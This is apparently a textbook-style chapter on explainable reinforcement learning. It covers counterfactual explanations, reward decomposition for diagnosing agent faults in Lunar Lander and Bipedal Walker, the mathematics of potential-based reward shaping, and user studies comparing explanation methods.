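Olson and colleagues tested whether counterfactual states could help non-experts find a flawed agent. They trained two Space Invaders agents with almost equal scores, one of which couldn't see its own ship. Thirty participants watched a video of each agent, and 57% picked the flawed one. They then studied 20 counterfactual states with the changes highlighted, noted which objects each agent seemed to pay attention to, and saw a chart of their own answers. Afterwards, 90% picked the flawed agent and 60% identified the flaw, which none had done before. In another group of 30, who saw the closest recorded frames instead of generated ones, the share who picked the flawed agent fell from 63% to 47%, but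 this drop was not statistically significant.

The flaw suited the method because the ship never moved in any of the flawed agent's counterfactual states, so participants could notice the pattern over several images. They could do so even if most of the images failed to change the agent's action, and Huber and colleagues later found that only 17% of the images for this agent produced the intended action. The study is therefore good evidence that a set of counterfactuals can reveal an object the agent ignores, but not that each image correctly explains a decision.

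Huber and colleagues gave participants a harder task with three Pac-Man agents. The first had the normal reward, which favours eating blue ghosts. The second earned rewards only for power pills, and the third earned them for staying alive. Participants saw five important states for each agent and chose the objects that mattered most to its strategy, with one point available per agent. The average score was 0.8 out of 3 without counterfactuals, 1.18 with Olson and colleagues' method and 1.65 with GANterfactual-RL.

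The true benefit may be somewhat smaller. Each group started with 30 people, but the researchers excluded seven from the GANterfactual-RL group and none from the group without counterfactuals. One reason for exclusion was never looking at a counterfactual, which could apply only to people who had them. The exclusions may therefore have removed careless participants from only one of these groups.

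Participants also chose an agent to play for them, either to score points or to survive, and counterfactuals made no significant difference here. Huber and colleagues suggest that choosing well also requires knowledge of the game. An aggressive agent can earn very high rewards by eating blue ghosts, although people often assume that an agent that survives longer will score more. Anyone choosing an agent for a job should therefore measure how well each one does it, even if the explanations are clear.

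Huber and colleagues also report that their participants reached 50% of the maximum score, 10 percentage points below those in the reward-decomposition study by Septon and colleagues. However, 1.65 out of 3 is 55%, so the gap is only about 5 points.

Even the corrected gap means little, because the tasks were different. For each pair of reward types, Septon and colleagues' participants said whether the agent preferred one, the other or neither, so a random answer had a one in three chance of being right. Huber and colleagues' participants chose from six objects, so one random pick had a one in six chance. The agents also differed. A score of 55% on the harder task could reflect better understanding than 60% on the easier one. Separate studies can show whether people given each method did better than that study's comparison group, but ranking the methods would require randomly assigning people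 to them and using the same agents and questions.

Gajcin and Dusparic assigned 63 participants to see counterfactuals from RACCER and 58 to see those from GANterfactual-RL. Everyone studied two agents playing the dragon game and then predicted their actions in new states without explanations. The RACCER group was right 76.19% of the time and the other group 70.94%, a small but statistically significant difference. When participants had to choose the agent that would keep costs low or finish quickly, the RACCER group was right 53.17% of the time and the other group 58.62%. This difference was not significant, and neither result is much better than guessing between two agents. Both groups saw explanations, so the study doesn't show how much either method helped.

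ACTER's study had a more discouraging result. Sixty non-experts saw ten highway crashes with explanations. Half the participants were told which earlier action to change and what to do instead, while the others were told only which action to change. In nine new crashes without explanations, the two groups identified the right action about equally often, 42.59% and 42.22% of the time, and found a way to prevent the crash in 17.03% and 18.5% of cases. The full explanations did not help people diagnose or correct failures any better than the shorter ones, but they made people more confident in their understanding. Gajcin and Dusparic suspect that the task was too complex, because participants had to reason about a chain of actions instead of a single state. They leave open whether experts would benefit.

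A more recent study, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025), found a large benefit for non-experts. Its agents learn a *world model*, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The study adds a reverse model, trained on the same experience in the opposite order, which predicts the state before an action from the action and its result. When a user wanted a different action, the reverse model generates a scene from which that action would have led to the expected result.

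In one experiment, 70 people watched a simulated robot struggle to make coffee in four scenarios. The researchers had moved, blocked or removed an object in each scenario, and participants had to identify the change. Those who also saw what the agent expected the scene to look like were right 65% of the time, compared with 27% for the others. Random guessing would succeed one time in 16. The two groups took about the same time.

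Singh and colleagues deliberately trained each agent in one fixed environment so that it would fail when something changed. The generated images therefore probably looked much like that environment, and participants could find the problem by comparing two pictures. An agent trained in many different kitchens would have no single expected layout, so its images might be less helpful. The researchers do not report how often the agent would have taken the desired action in the generated scene. A programmer can test this by recreating the scene in a simulator and running the agent.

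## Finding and repairing faults in an agent

A counterfactual can help explain one bad action, but a programmer whose agent performs badly overall may not know what kind of fault to look for. MacGlashan and colleagues list several possibilities. The inputs may lack necessary information, the parts of the reward may be badly balanced, the agent may have explored too little, or the network may be too small. Any of these can produce the same low score, so developers often change something, retrain and see whether the score improves. Component values allow a more orderly search:

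1. Compare each component value with the reward of that type that the agent goes on to receive.
2. Check that no penalty has a positive value and no bonus a negative one.
3. Find out which reward types determine the agent's choices.
4. Change one thing that should remove the suspected cause.
5. Retrain, and compare the new agent with the old one.

The first two checks come before the third because an RDX calculated from wrong values can send the programmer after the wrong reward type.

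### The reward in Lunar Lander

Most of the published examples come from Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to settle on a landing pad. At each step, it can fire its main engine, fire one of two side engines or do nothing. The source code, *lunar_lander.py*, gives 100 points for coming to rest safely and −100 for crashing or leaving the frame. Each step costs 0.30 points if the main engine is firing and 0.03 if a side engine is. The rest is shaping reward, which the code calculates from a score for the current state:

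Φ = −100 × distance from the pad − 100 × speed − 100 × tilt + 10 × legs on the ground

The shaping reward for a step is the change in this score, so a lander that slows from 0.5 to 0.4 in the code's units earns 10 points if nothing else changes.

Farama's *MO-Lunar-Lander* is a version of Lunar Lander with the reward already split into four types: landing or crashing, shaping, and the fuel costs of the main and side engines. The original code replaces the whole reward with 100 or −100 on the last step of each episode. Anyone who splits that reward by hand must set the other types to 0 on that step, or the parts won't add up to the reward.

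### Comparing predictions with rewards received

For the first check, the programmer records an episode and, for each step, plots each component value next to the discounted reward of that type that followed. One episode is enough only if chance has little effect on the rewards. If the lander comes down safely half the time from some state, the correct landing value there is about half the discounted bonus, but a single episode brings either all of the bonus or none. The programmer then has to average over many episodes.

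MacGlashan and colleagues made this comparison for an agent that had already learned to land. Its predictions generally matched the rewards, but they all went flat near the end of an episode. This was right for most reward types, since a lander at rest burns no fuel and receives no shaping reward, but wrong for the landing bonus. The simulator waits many steps after touchdown before giving the bonus, and the bonus's discounted value rises during the wait. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 100 is worth 67 when it is 40 steps away and 82 when it is 20 steps away. But the agent's inputs don't change during the wait, so the network has to give the same prediction at every step.

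The repair was a new input, a timer that counts the steps since the lander stopped moving. To test it, MacGlashan and colleagues recorded 2,000 episodes with the existing policy and trained two new networks to predict the landing bonus, one with the timer and one without. They compared the predictions with the actual rewards over the last 25 steps of 200 successful landings. The timer reduced the typical error from 5.61 points to 1.05 and raised the correlation from 0.521 to 0.996.

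This is strong evidence that the timer supplies the missing information, but it doesn't show that an agent with a timer lands better. The test is still a useful example for other projects because it takes little time. A programmer who suspects a missing input can train a predictor on recorded episodes before spending days retraining the agent.

### Penalties that look like gains

A crash never earns points, so the crash component should never be above 0. The same is true of the two fuel penalties, and the landing component should never be below 0. A short program can check these limits for every state in a recording.

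Juozapaitis and colleagues found very large positive values for some penalties in their HRA agent. They traced these to Adam, an optimizer that adapts the size of each correction to the network's weights. Early in training, Adam can push the estimate for a penalty slightly above 0. The agent calculates later targets from its own estimates, so the error can grow. If every update added 0.1 to the target, with a discount factor of 0.99, the error could grow to 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10. Without component values, the fault would be very hard to notice, because a positive Q-value is normal. To confirm the cause, a programmer could retrain the agent with a different optimizer and see whether the positive values disappear.

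In their example, a penalty for high speed, a positive value is not necessarily wrong, because the published source code makes this part of the reward positive whenever the lander slows down. The sign check applies only if the modified simulator in their experiment made this part a pure penalty. With the published formula, the programmer can check for an upper limit instead. The lander can never earn more than 100 times its current speed in total by slowing down, so any value above that is an error.

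MacGlashan and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem. Once their agent had learned to land, its crash values drifted back and forth across 0. They corrected this by limiting the target for each update:

y_crash = min(0, r_crash + γ Q_crash(s′, a′))

Adding a term to the training loss that penalized any crash prediction above 0 kept the predictions negative and made them easier to read, but the agent landed no better than before. The drift was strongest when the agent's memory held 20,000 experiences instead of the usual million, and the published comparison uses the smaller memory.

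Such a constraint makes the sign check less useful for debugging, because the crash component will then almost always pass it, whether or not the underlying error has been fixed. A value of −1 where the true value is −30 has the right sign but is still badly wrong, so the programmer still needs to compare the component's values with actual rewards.

### What the lander's choices depend on

With discrete actions, an RDX or MSX shows which reward types decide a choice. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained a drDQN agent that consistently landed safely, then, in a state near the pad, compared firing the main engine with doing nothing. The MSX consisted mainly of two shaping rewards, for speed and for distance from the pad, although they had expected the crash penalty to matter most. The pattern was similar at other decision points. They consider this important for developers to know, because the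 shaping reward is only there to help the agent learn.

The HRA agent never learned to land and instead flew out of the frame or toppled over. An RDX from just before a crash showed that the agent preferred doing nothing to firing the main engine because doing nothing avoided penalties for fuel, speed and tilt.

The fuel penalty does not appear to be too high, though a programmer might conclude that it is. At 0.30 points per step, firing the main engine forever loses at most 0.30 / (1 − 0.99) = 30 points after discounting, while a crash 100 steps away loses about 37. drDQN also learned to land with the same reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues attribute the problem to the algorithm, since HRA learns each component value independently of the others. Reducing the fuel penalty would not have fixed this.

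### Why some shaping rewards should cancel out

Whether large shaping bars indicate a fault depends on the kind of shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that one kind leaves the best policy unchanged. The programmer chooses a *potential* Φ(s), a number for how promising each state is, and adds this reward for every move from *s* to *s′*:

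F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up these rewards over an episode that visits the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N:

Σ γᵏ [γΦ(s_{k+1}) − Φ(s_k)] = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The sum runs from k = 0 to N − 1. Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the potential is 0 in the final state, only −Φ(s₀) remains.

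To apply this to an RDX, let s₀ be the state in which the agent makes the choice. The action affects every later state but not s₀, so the shaping component of every action is −Φ(s₀), and the difference in that component between any two actions is 0. This holds for any policy, and also when outcomes depend on chance, because every possible episode from s₀ has the same shaping total.

For example, suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the current state has a potential of −10. Whether the lander moves towards the pad or away from it, the episode ends one step later with a potential of 0.

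| First move | Next potential | Shaping reward, first step | Shaping reward, second step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the pad | −5 | 5.5 | 5 | 5.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 10 |
| Away from the pad | −20 | −8 | 20 | −8 + 0.9 × 20 = 10 |

Moving towards the pad has a 13.5-point advantage on the first step, which can help an agent early in training. Over the whole episode, the advantage disappears.

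For this to work, the potential must be 0 wherever an episode stops, even if it stops only because time has run out. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step takes back the potential added by the one before, but no step follows the last one to take back its potential. Grześ gives an example with two endings. One is worth 100 points and has a potential of 10, while the other is worth nothing and has a potential of 1,000. From a state with a potential of 0, the shaped rewards are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the worthless ending looks better whenever γ is above about 0.1.

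If an agent has this kind of shaping, a large shaping bar in an RDX means that the agent's estimates are wrong or the program doesn't pay the reward the programmer intended. The programmer should check for a missing γ and for a final potential other than 0. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes another possible error, which can occur when the potential changes during training. If the program recalculates Φ(s′) for a stored experience but keeps the old Φ(s), the terms no longer cancel. Some estimation error is also likely with neural networks. Bahrpeyma cites an experiment in which adding a constant to the potential changed how well shaping worked, although in theory it should make no difference.

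Lunar Lander uses a different shaping reward, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which leaves out the discount factor and so adds (1 − γ)Φ(s′) to every step. When γ is 0.99 and Φ(s′) is −100, the lander loses an extra point per step, more than three times the penalty for firing the main engine. The code also omits the shaping reward on the last step, so the total depends on Φ just before the end, which is about 20 for a lander at rest on the pad and much lower for one about to crash at high speed.

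If the simulator used by Juozapaitis and colleagues kept this formula, even correct component values would include large shaping differences. Any fault would then lie in the reward the agent was trained on. A programmer who wants shaping to help with learning without affecting the final choices can multiply the new score by γ and set the shaping reward on the last step to −Φ(s). In a well-trained agent, the shaping bars should then shrink to almost nothing.

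### Measuring influence when actions are continuous

An RDX compares two particular actions, which is awkward when the agent can set its engines to any level. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore define the *influence* of a reward type as how much the agent's action would change without it. The exact answer would require training a new agent without each type, so they calculate only the first small step towards a new action:

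I_c(s) = λ ‖∇Q(s, a) − ∇Q₋c(s, a)‖

Here ∇Q is the list of slopes showing how quickly the Q-value changes as each part of the action changes, Q₋c is the Q-value without type *c*, and λ is the size of the step. The bars ‖ ‖ mean the length of the list, calculated by Pythagoras' theorem. Because Q − Q₋c is the weighted component value w_c Q_c, influence equals λ times the length of the list of slopes of this weighted value.

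Here are invented numbers for a car that controls its steering and acceleration, with all weights equal to 1 and λ = 0.1:

| Reward type | Component value | Slope, steering | Slope, acceleration | Influence | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | −2 | 3 | −4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Speed | 22 | 0 | 4 | 0.4 | 40% |
| Fuel | −6 | 0 | −1 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Staying on the road | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

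With all four types, the slopes add up to (3, −1), so the next small step would change the action by (0.3, −0.1). The car would steer further and accelerate slightly less. Without the collision type, the step would be (0, 0.3), so the car would only accelerate more. The distance between the two steps, 0.5, is the collision type's influence. The reward for staying on the road has by far the largest component value but no influence, because the agent expects this reward whether or not it changes its action slightly.

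The measure covers only small changes, so the reward type for staying on the road could matter a great deal and still have an influence of 0, even if steering slightly harder would take the car off the road. Also, once the agent has found the best action, the slopes add up to 0 unless that action is at the limit of its range. No type can then have more than half of the influence, however important it is. Changes in the shares over time are therefore more informative than a single figure.

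MacGlashan and colleagues tracked each reward component's average share over ten training runs in Lunar Lander. The crash penalty's share was large at first and then declined, while the landing bonus had almost no influence early on. The shaping rewards for position, tilt and speed kept large shares throughout, which the researchers take as a possible sign of overreliance on shaping. Juozapaitis and colleagues had found the same pattern with a different algorithm and measure, so it is unlikely to be caused by either, and the reward formula is a simpler explanation.

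### A walker that learns to stand still

Influence was more useful in Bipedal Walker Hardcore, where a two-legged robot must cross obstacles. The robot earns rewards for moving forward and a small shaping reward for keeping its head steady, and it is penalized for falling and for using its motors. A robot that moves at random is far more likely to fall than to walk, so early in training it can learn to avoid the penalty for falling by standing still.

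Early in training, the forward component was near 0, and so was the forward reward the robot received. The first check found no fault because the agent correctly expected no progress from its current policy. The problem appeared in the influence shares, where the falling penalty dominated the agent's decisions at first and forward progress overtook it only as the robot learned to walk.

MacGlashan and colleagues therefore reduced the weight on falling to 0.01 at the start of training and gradually raised it to 1, which restored the original reward. Over the first 200,000 training steps, robots trained this way made significantly more forward progress than those trained with a constant weight. The critic can still learn about falls while the weight is low, because the weight applies only when the program adds up the component values. On a physical robot, however, the early falls could be expensive.

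The published formula for this schedule is w(t) = tanh(0.0004 × (t − 100)) after the first 100 steps. MacGlashan and colleagues report that the weight came close to 1 after a million steps, but if *t* counts single steps, the formula reaches 0.96 after only 5,000. The schedule is therefore worth plotting before copying.

Influence can also help explain single episodes of a trained walker. In one episode, the reward for forward progress dominated except at two moments. At the first, the robot was about to fall into a pit, and forward progress dominated again once it had steadied itself. At the second, it was stuck in front of an obstacle and stood still to avoid falling. If the obstacle can be crossed, the agent may need more exploration.

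### Changing one thing and comparing

A diagnosis is a guess until the programmer has tested it. *FARL* (2026) describes an automated system for designing reinforcement learning agents, in which each diagnosis must predict what a change will improve. Suppose a robot touches an object but rarely moves it towards the target. If the robot is rewarded for approaching the object but not for keeping hold of it, a new reward should make the robot hold it for longer. If the robot's inputs make it hard to tell where the target is, better inputs should lead to more movement towards the target. Changing both at once might solve the problem without showing which explanation was right.

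The comparison needs a measure whose definition doesn't change with the rewards. After a programmer doubles a penalty, the old and new versions can still be compared by their share of safe landings, but not by their total reward. Training results also vary by chance, so each version needs several runs. MacGlashan and colleagues used ten for the walker.

Acting on a diagnosis without such a comparison can do harm. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) tests a system in which a language model writes reward functions and automatic detectors trigger revisions. Without the detector for weak shaping, the success rate on one task fell from 93% to 64%. But removing the detector for reward hacking raised the success rate on another task from 71% to 100%, probably because its false alarms had led to unnecessary revisions. Each figure averages only three training runs, so the exact sizes of these effects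 are uncertain.

MacGlashan and colleagues warn that component values represent the agent's beliefs, not the truth. The walker shows why reweighting these values can't predict what a retrained agent would do. While it stands still, its forward component is about 0, and multiplying that by ten leaves it at about 0. Judging by the reweighted values, a larger reward for moving forward would make no difference, but an agent retrained with that reward might well learn to walk.

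The published repairs are demonstrations on standard test problems. MacGlashan and colleagues note that SAC-D eventually learns good policies for both Lunar Lander and the walker without extra tuning. The cases show that component values can reveal real faults, but not how much time they save in a new project where nobody knows what is wrong. Measuring that would require a controlled comparison of programmers who have component values with programmers who don't.

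### Faults that appear only over many episodes

Some faults show up only in a pattern of decisions. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that plays the same song, *The Final Countdown*, for 10% of requests. Each time, the song may be a reasonable choice, so explaining a single decision would not reveal the fault.

Behaviour-explainable reinforcement learning (BXRL) centres on a *behaviour measure*, a function *m* that takes a policy and returns a number for how strongly the policy shows a certain behaviour. The measure is usually an average over a fixed set of situations. For the car that brakes on clear roads, the programmer could collect recorded scenes with a clear road and average the policy's probability of braking across them. If the probabilities in four scenes are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, the measure is 0.5.

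A measure can also be a contrast between two probabilities. The programmer could use the probability of braking in a scene with a shadow minus the probability in the same scene without it. Another contrast compares two actions in one scene, as an RDX does, but uses their probabilities instead of their values, so it also works for PPO agents.

Because the scenes are fixed, calculating the measure doesn't require running the simulator, and chance events on the road can't affect the result. The programmer can also calculate how each weight in the network affects the measure. Rachum and colleagues propose to use this in adapted versions of three existing methods:

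| Existing method | What the adapted version would show for the braking car | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Data attribution for PPO | Which training experiences made braking on clear roads more likely | It covers only one round of training at a time |
| SVERL-P | How much each input, such as the distance to the next car, contributes to the habit | Exact calculation is practical only for about 20 inputs or fewer |
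| COUNTERPOL | The smallest change to the policy that would reduce the habit to a chosen level | Several different changes may be equally small |

BXRL analyses how to adapt these methods but does not implement the adaptations. It provides a way to state what to explain, but it has not yet produced an explanation or tested one on users. Data attribution faces a serious difficulty, because an experience can change the policy and so affect all the data the agent collects afterwards. *RL-IF* (2026) calls the one-round approach myopic and measures influence by removing an experience and following the effect through to the end of training.

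Rachum and colleagues do demonstrate measurement. They built HighJax, a driving simulator with a four-lane highway and fifty other vehicles, and trained a PPO agent in it. The reward is −1 for a collision, up to 0.4 per step for speed and up to 0.1 for keeping to the right. In the first million steps, the agent learned to slow down and keep right, and its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.37, then reached 0.85 by four million steps. It then began to drive faster and crashed more often.

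To track this, the researchers picked six scenes in which changing lanes or accelerating had led to a crash two steps later. They plotted how the average probability of the agent repeating the fatal action changed during training. However, they found the explanation for the extra crashes by splitting the agent's rewards by type. The agent gained more from speed than it lost through collisions. It earns as much in two and a half steps at full speed as it loses in one collision, not counting the rewards it misses after a crash.

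The choice of scenes is the method's main weakness. Rachum and colleagues describe measuring overtaking with a scene in which the next car is 20 metres ahead. An agent that prefers to pull out at 10 metres would get a low score, although it overtakes just as often. A scene may also be one the agent never reaches, where training may have left its behaviour more or less arbitrary. Overtaking consists of several actions in sequence, so one scene can't capture it.

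Even so, a programmer can use a behaviour measure to check a repair. If the car brakes less on the stored scenes after retraining, the repair has probably had some effect. The programmer should also run the new agent in the simulator and count its unnecessary stops, because it may have stopped braking for the stored shadows and started braking for others.

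## Testing whether an explanation helps the person using it

The researchers who diagnosed the lander and the walker had designed the charts and trained the agents themselves. A programmer seeing such charts for the first time may learn less from them or draw the wrong conclusion. Only tests with people can show whether this happens, and they are fairly rare. Milani and colleagues found user studies in 12 of the 49 papers they surveyed in 2022, and Towers and colleagues cite a later version of the survey that found them in 16 of 74. Milani and colleagues also warn that asking people whether they believe an explanation is useful does not show that it is.

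### Four principles for explanations

Anderson and colleagues designed their user study around four principles that Kulesza and colleagues proposed in 2015 for explaining AI systems to non-experts. An explanation should be *sound*, so everything in it is true of the system, and *complete*, so it leaves nothing out. It should also be *iterative*, letting people build their understanding in small steps, and it should not *overwhelm* them. Kulesza and colleagues found that non-experts formed better mental models (working understandings of how the system decides) from explanations that followed these principles than from less sound or less complete ones.

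The principles can conflict. The fruit-collecting program's 36 component values per move are complete but hard to take in. A minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) is easy to read, but it may omit the reward type that contains the fault.

A chart of an agent's own estimates can correctly show what determined a choice even when those estimates are wrong about future rewards, as with HRA in Cliffworld. Anderson and colleagues' agent also had wrong estimates, and some participants noticed.

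### Reward bars and saliency maps in a strategy game

Anderson and colleagues tested their tank game on 124 people at Oregon State University. They excluded computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course, but 78% of the participants had played similar games for at least ten hours. One group saw reward bars, which chart the component values for each action. Another saw saliency maps, a third saw both, and a control group saw only the game and the score.

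Each two-hour session covered 14 of the agent's decisions. For each decision, participants looked at the map and predicted which of four quadrants the agent would attack. They then saw its choice and, outside the control group, the explanation. Because the prediction came first, it tested what people had learned from earlier explanations rather than whether they could read the current chart. At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions. The researchers scored the descriptions with a rubric that gave 25% for each of four basic ideas, with small additions and deductions for details.

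The group with both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than the control group (p = 0.005). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect. Neither the bars nor the maps alone produced a significant improvement over the control group, but with only about 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from either. When the researchers compared everyone who had seen bars with everyone who hadn't, the difference was significant (p = 0.012). The same comparison for maps gave weaker evidence (p = 0.086). Both comparisons include the group that saw both explanations, so they can't show how well either works alone.

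The two explanations seem to have helped people notice different things:

| What participants noticed | People who mentioned it | How many had seen the relevant explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to maximize its score | 46 | 36 had seen bars |
| It takes future rewards into account | 13 | 9 had seen bars |
| It exaggerates the risk of hitting its allies | 8 | 8 had seen bars |
| It behaves differently when it is about to die | 15 | 10 had seen maps |

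The exaggerated risk matters most to a programmer because it is a fault in the agent's estimates. The agent predicted large penalties for damaging friendly units, even when it was about to attack an enemy. Yet after training, it appeared to attack friendly units only when it had no other option. Anderson and colleagues had trained it with decomposed SARSA, so its value estimates reflected the random attacks it made while exploring. One participant suggested that the agent was worried about a future map with four friendly forts on it.

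If the bars had made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 250 chance that all eight of these people came from the half who saw them. That figure overstates the evidence, because the researchers used 18 categories to analyse the descriptions and reported the four with particularly interesting differences. The result shows that non-experts can find a fault this way without being told to look for one, but only about one in eight of the people who saw the bars mentioned it.

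### When more explanation made predictions worse

The prediction results were less favourable. Accuracy varied greatly between decisions, and no group improved over the session. In two cases, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group predicted these choices better than by guessing. Everyone who had only the bars got the same one wrong. The agent's own health was important to that choice, and people needed the maps to see how important.

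In another case, most people expected the agent to attack a weak tank that threatened a friendly unit, but it attacked an enemy fort elsewhere. Only 19 people predicted this, and about two thirds of them had seen reward bars. One explained that destroying a fort would earn more points than destroying a tank.

On three decisions, the group with both explanations had the lowest accuracy and the control group had the highest. On one of these, the control group could succeed with the simple rule that the agent would attack the enemy with the least health. Some people with both explanations tried to account for everything they had seen and chose another target. At every decision, this group also needed more time than adding the extra time for bars to the extra time for maps would predict. It ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

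The timing is better evidence of overload than the three low scores, because it was consistent across all 14 decisions. With four groups, some group will come last several times by chance. Anderson and colleagues suggest providing explanations on demand, since at least 75% of the control group predicted four of the decisions correctly without an explanation.

Counting predictions as right or wrong also hides how badly someone has misunderstood the agent. Suppose the agent values attacking one fort at 121, another fort at 120 and a friendly city at −80, so it attacks the first fort. Predicting the second fort shows a much better understanding of the agent than predicting the city, but both predictions score zero. A researcher could instead record the difference between the agent's values for the chosen and predicted actions, which is 1 for the second fort and 201 for the city.

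### Reward bars and videos of behaviour

Septon and colleagues tested whether reward bars help people work out an agent's priorities. After excluding careless responses, they had 127 participants for a highway driving task and 159 for Pac-Man. The highway agents had different rewards. For example, one earned 8 for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for being in the right-most lane, while another earned 1, 3 and 8 for the same things. For each pair of reward types, participants said which one the agent preferred or whether it was indifferent.

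The researchers chose eight situations for each highway agent and five for each Pac-Man agent, either at random or with HIGHLIGHTS. Half of the groups watched a short video of each situation, and the others saw a still image with reward bars. In both tasks, participants who saw reward bars identified the agents' priorities significantly better than those who watched videos. Choosing situations with HIGHLIGHTS rather than at random improved results only for the Pac-Man videos, and it made no significant difference overall for participants who saw reward bars.

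Septon and colleagues looked separately at two comparisons in which the agent's preference was small:

| What participants saw | Highway: speeding up preferred to changing lanes | Pac-Man: blue ghosts preferred to normal pills |
|---|---|---|
| Random videos | 18% correct | 12% correct |
| HIGHLIGHTS videos | 26% | 30% |
| Random images with bars | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS images with bars | 55% | 31% |

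They take these results as a sign that combining the two methods can help with close comparisons. The highway results fit that interpretation, though their margins of error are wide. In Pac-Man, however, the combination did no better than HIGHLIGHTS videos alone, and no group scored above the one in three expected from random answers.

The overall advantage of reward bars should be treated with caution because the task required almost exactly the information the bars display. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward decomposition may have been "too suited" to it. In Pac-Man, they showed bars only for the action the agent chose, so participants could often answer by finding the tallest bar. But a large component value need not influence a choice, as the car's reward for staying on the road showed. The researchers had also worked out the Pac-Man agents' priorities partly from Q-values,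 so the answer key and the explanation were not fully independent.

Because Septon and colleagues trained the agents with HRA, the bars showed what the agents based their choices on but did not reliably predict the rewards the agents would collect. The researchers checked that splitting the reward did not reduce the highway agent's score, but this check doesn't test whether the component values were accurate.

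Participants with reward bars saw still images while the others saw videos, so some of the benefit may have come from having time to study a fixed scene rather than from the bars. Crashing brought the highway agents a penalty of 3 and ended the episode, but there was no reward bar for crashes, so the study can't show whether reward bars help people notice that an agent takes too many risks.

Participants who saw reward bars answered more accurately than those who saw HIGHLIGHTS videos, but they were not noticeably more confident or satisfied, so a satisfaction survey alone would not have shown the benefit.

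### Identifying an agent's goal

Towers and colleagues tried to avoid relying on such opinions by asking questions with known answers. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One was rewarded for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, and one for surviving. The fourth lost 0.5 points for every step it stayed alive, so it learned to die quickly. In an online survey, 100 people saw a game situation with an explanation and chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Each person answered four questions for each of four explanation methods.

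The table groups "confident" and "very confident" answers together:

| Explanation | Correct | Share of answers given confidently | Correct when confident | Average rating for understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation from training | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Expected reward at each of the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
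| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

People were confident in more than half of their answers based on a description of the next action, but those answers were barely better than guesses. They also rated this explanation almost as highly as the training videos, which led to nearly twice as many correct answers. A developer choosing a method by these ratings would prefer the action description to the expected rewards, even though people answered more accurately with the expected rewards.

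The saliency maps repeatedly led people to the same mistakes, and the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that people assume an agent will look at whatever they would look at if they had its goal. The study is a fair test of saliency maps as explanations, but not as a way to find something to test in a simulator.

The method with expected rewards summarizes Towers and colleagues' temporal reward decomposition, which splits a Q-value by time and not by reward type, so people saw when the agent expected rewards but not what the rewards were for. It did well only for the agent that tried to die, where about half of the answers were correct, probably because this was the only agent with negative rewards. Accuracy was close to chance for the other three goals.

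A split by reward type would have made the task too easy, since a bar labelled "dots" reveals the goal. The study is therefore not evidence for or against reward decomposition by type. A suitable test would use agents that have the same reward types but differ in some other way, such as a wrong weight or a missing input.

Towers and colleagues conclude that user studies with different methods and tasks show the same worrying pattern, in which participants perform poorly but are highly confident. They include Septon and colleagues' study in this pattern, but that is too pessimistic, because reward bars clearly improved accuracy in that study. In both teams' studies, though, people's ratings were a poor guide to how well they understood an agent. Towers and colleagues also list weaknesses in their survey. Some participants found the explanations or the task confusing, four questions per method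 gave little data on each person, and there were no attention checks after the introduction.

### A dashboard for developers

Most participants in these studies were members of the public or students. *Explaining Online Reinforcement Learning Decisions of Self-Adaptive Systems* (Feit, Metzger and Pohl, 2022) presents XRL-DINE, an explanation tool for developers. Self-adaptive software changes its own configuration while it runs, for example by starting more web servers when traffic rises. An agent that controls such software may make thousands of decisions, and a developer can't read a chart for each one, so XRL-DINE combines reward decomposition with a search for moments worth examining.

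The dashboard displays the state, the rewards and the agent's actions over time, and marks two kinds of moment:

- A reward type disagrees strongly with the agent. The program checks whether that type alone would have chosen another action, and whether its component values differ enough between actions to matter.
- The agent, or one of its reward types, has reached a high or low point. The program trains a network to predict the next state after each action. If every predicted state is clearly worse than the current one, the moment is a high point, and if every one is clearly better, it is a low point.

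The developer can then open the component values for any moment. When these values are large and similar, their differences are hard to see, so the dashboard also shows *relative* values. It subtracts each type's lowest value from its values for all actions:

relative Q_c(s, a) = Q_c(s, a) − min Q_c(s, b)

The minimum is over all actions *b*. The numbers below are invented but follow the pattern of Feit and colleagues' example. Each cell gives the component value, with the relative value in brackets.

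| Reward type | Change nothing | Add a server | Remove a server |
|---|---|---|---|
| User satisfaction | 30.0 (1.4) | 29.5 (0.9) | 28.6 (0) |
| Revenue | 12.0 (0.2) | 12.6 (0.8) | 11.8 (0) |
| Running costs | −8.0 (0.5) | −8.5 (0) | −7.8 (0.7) |
| Total | 34.0 (2.1) | 33.6 (1.7) | 32.6 (0.7) |

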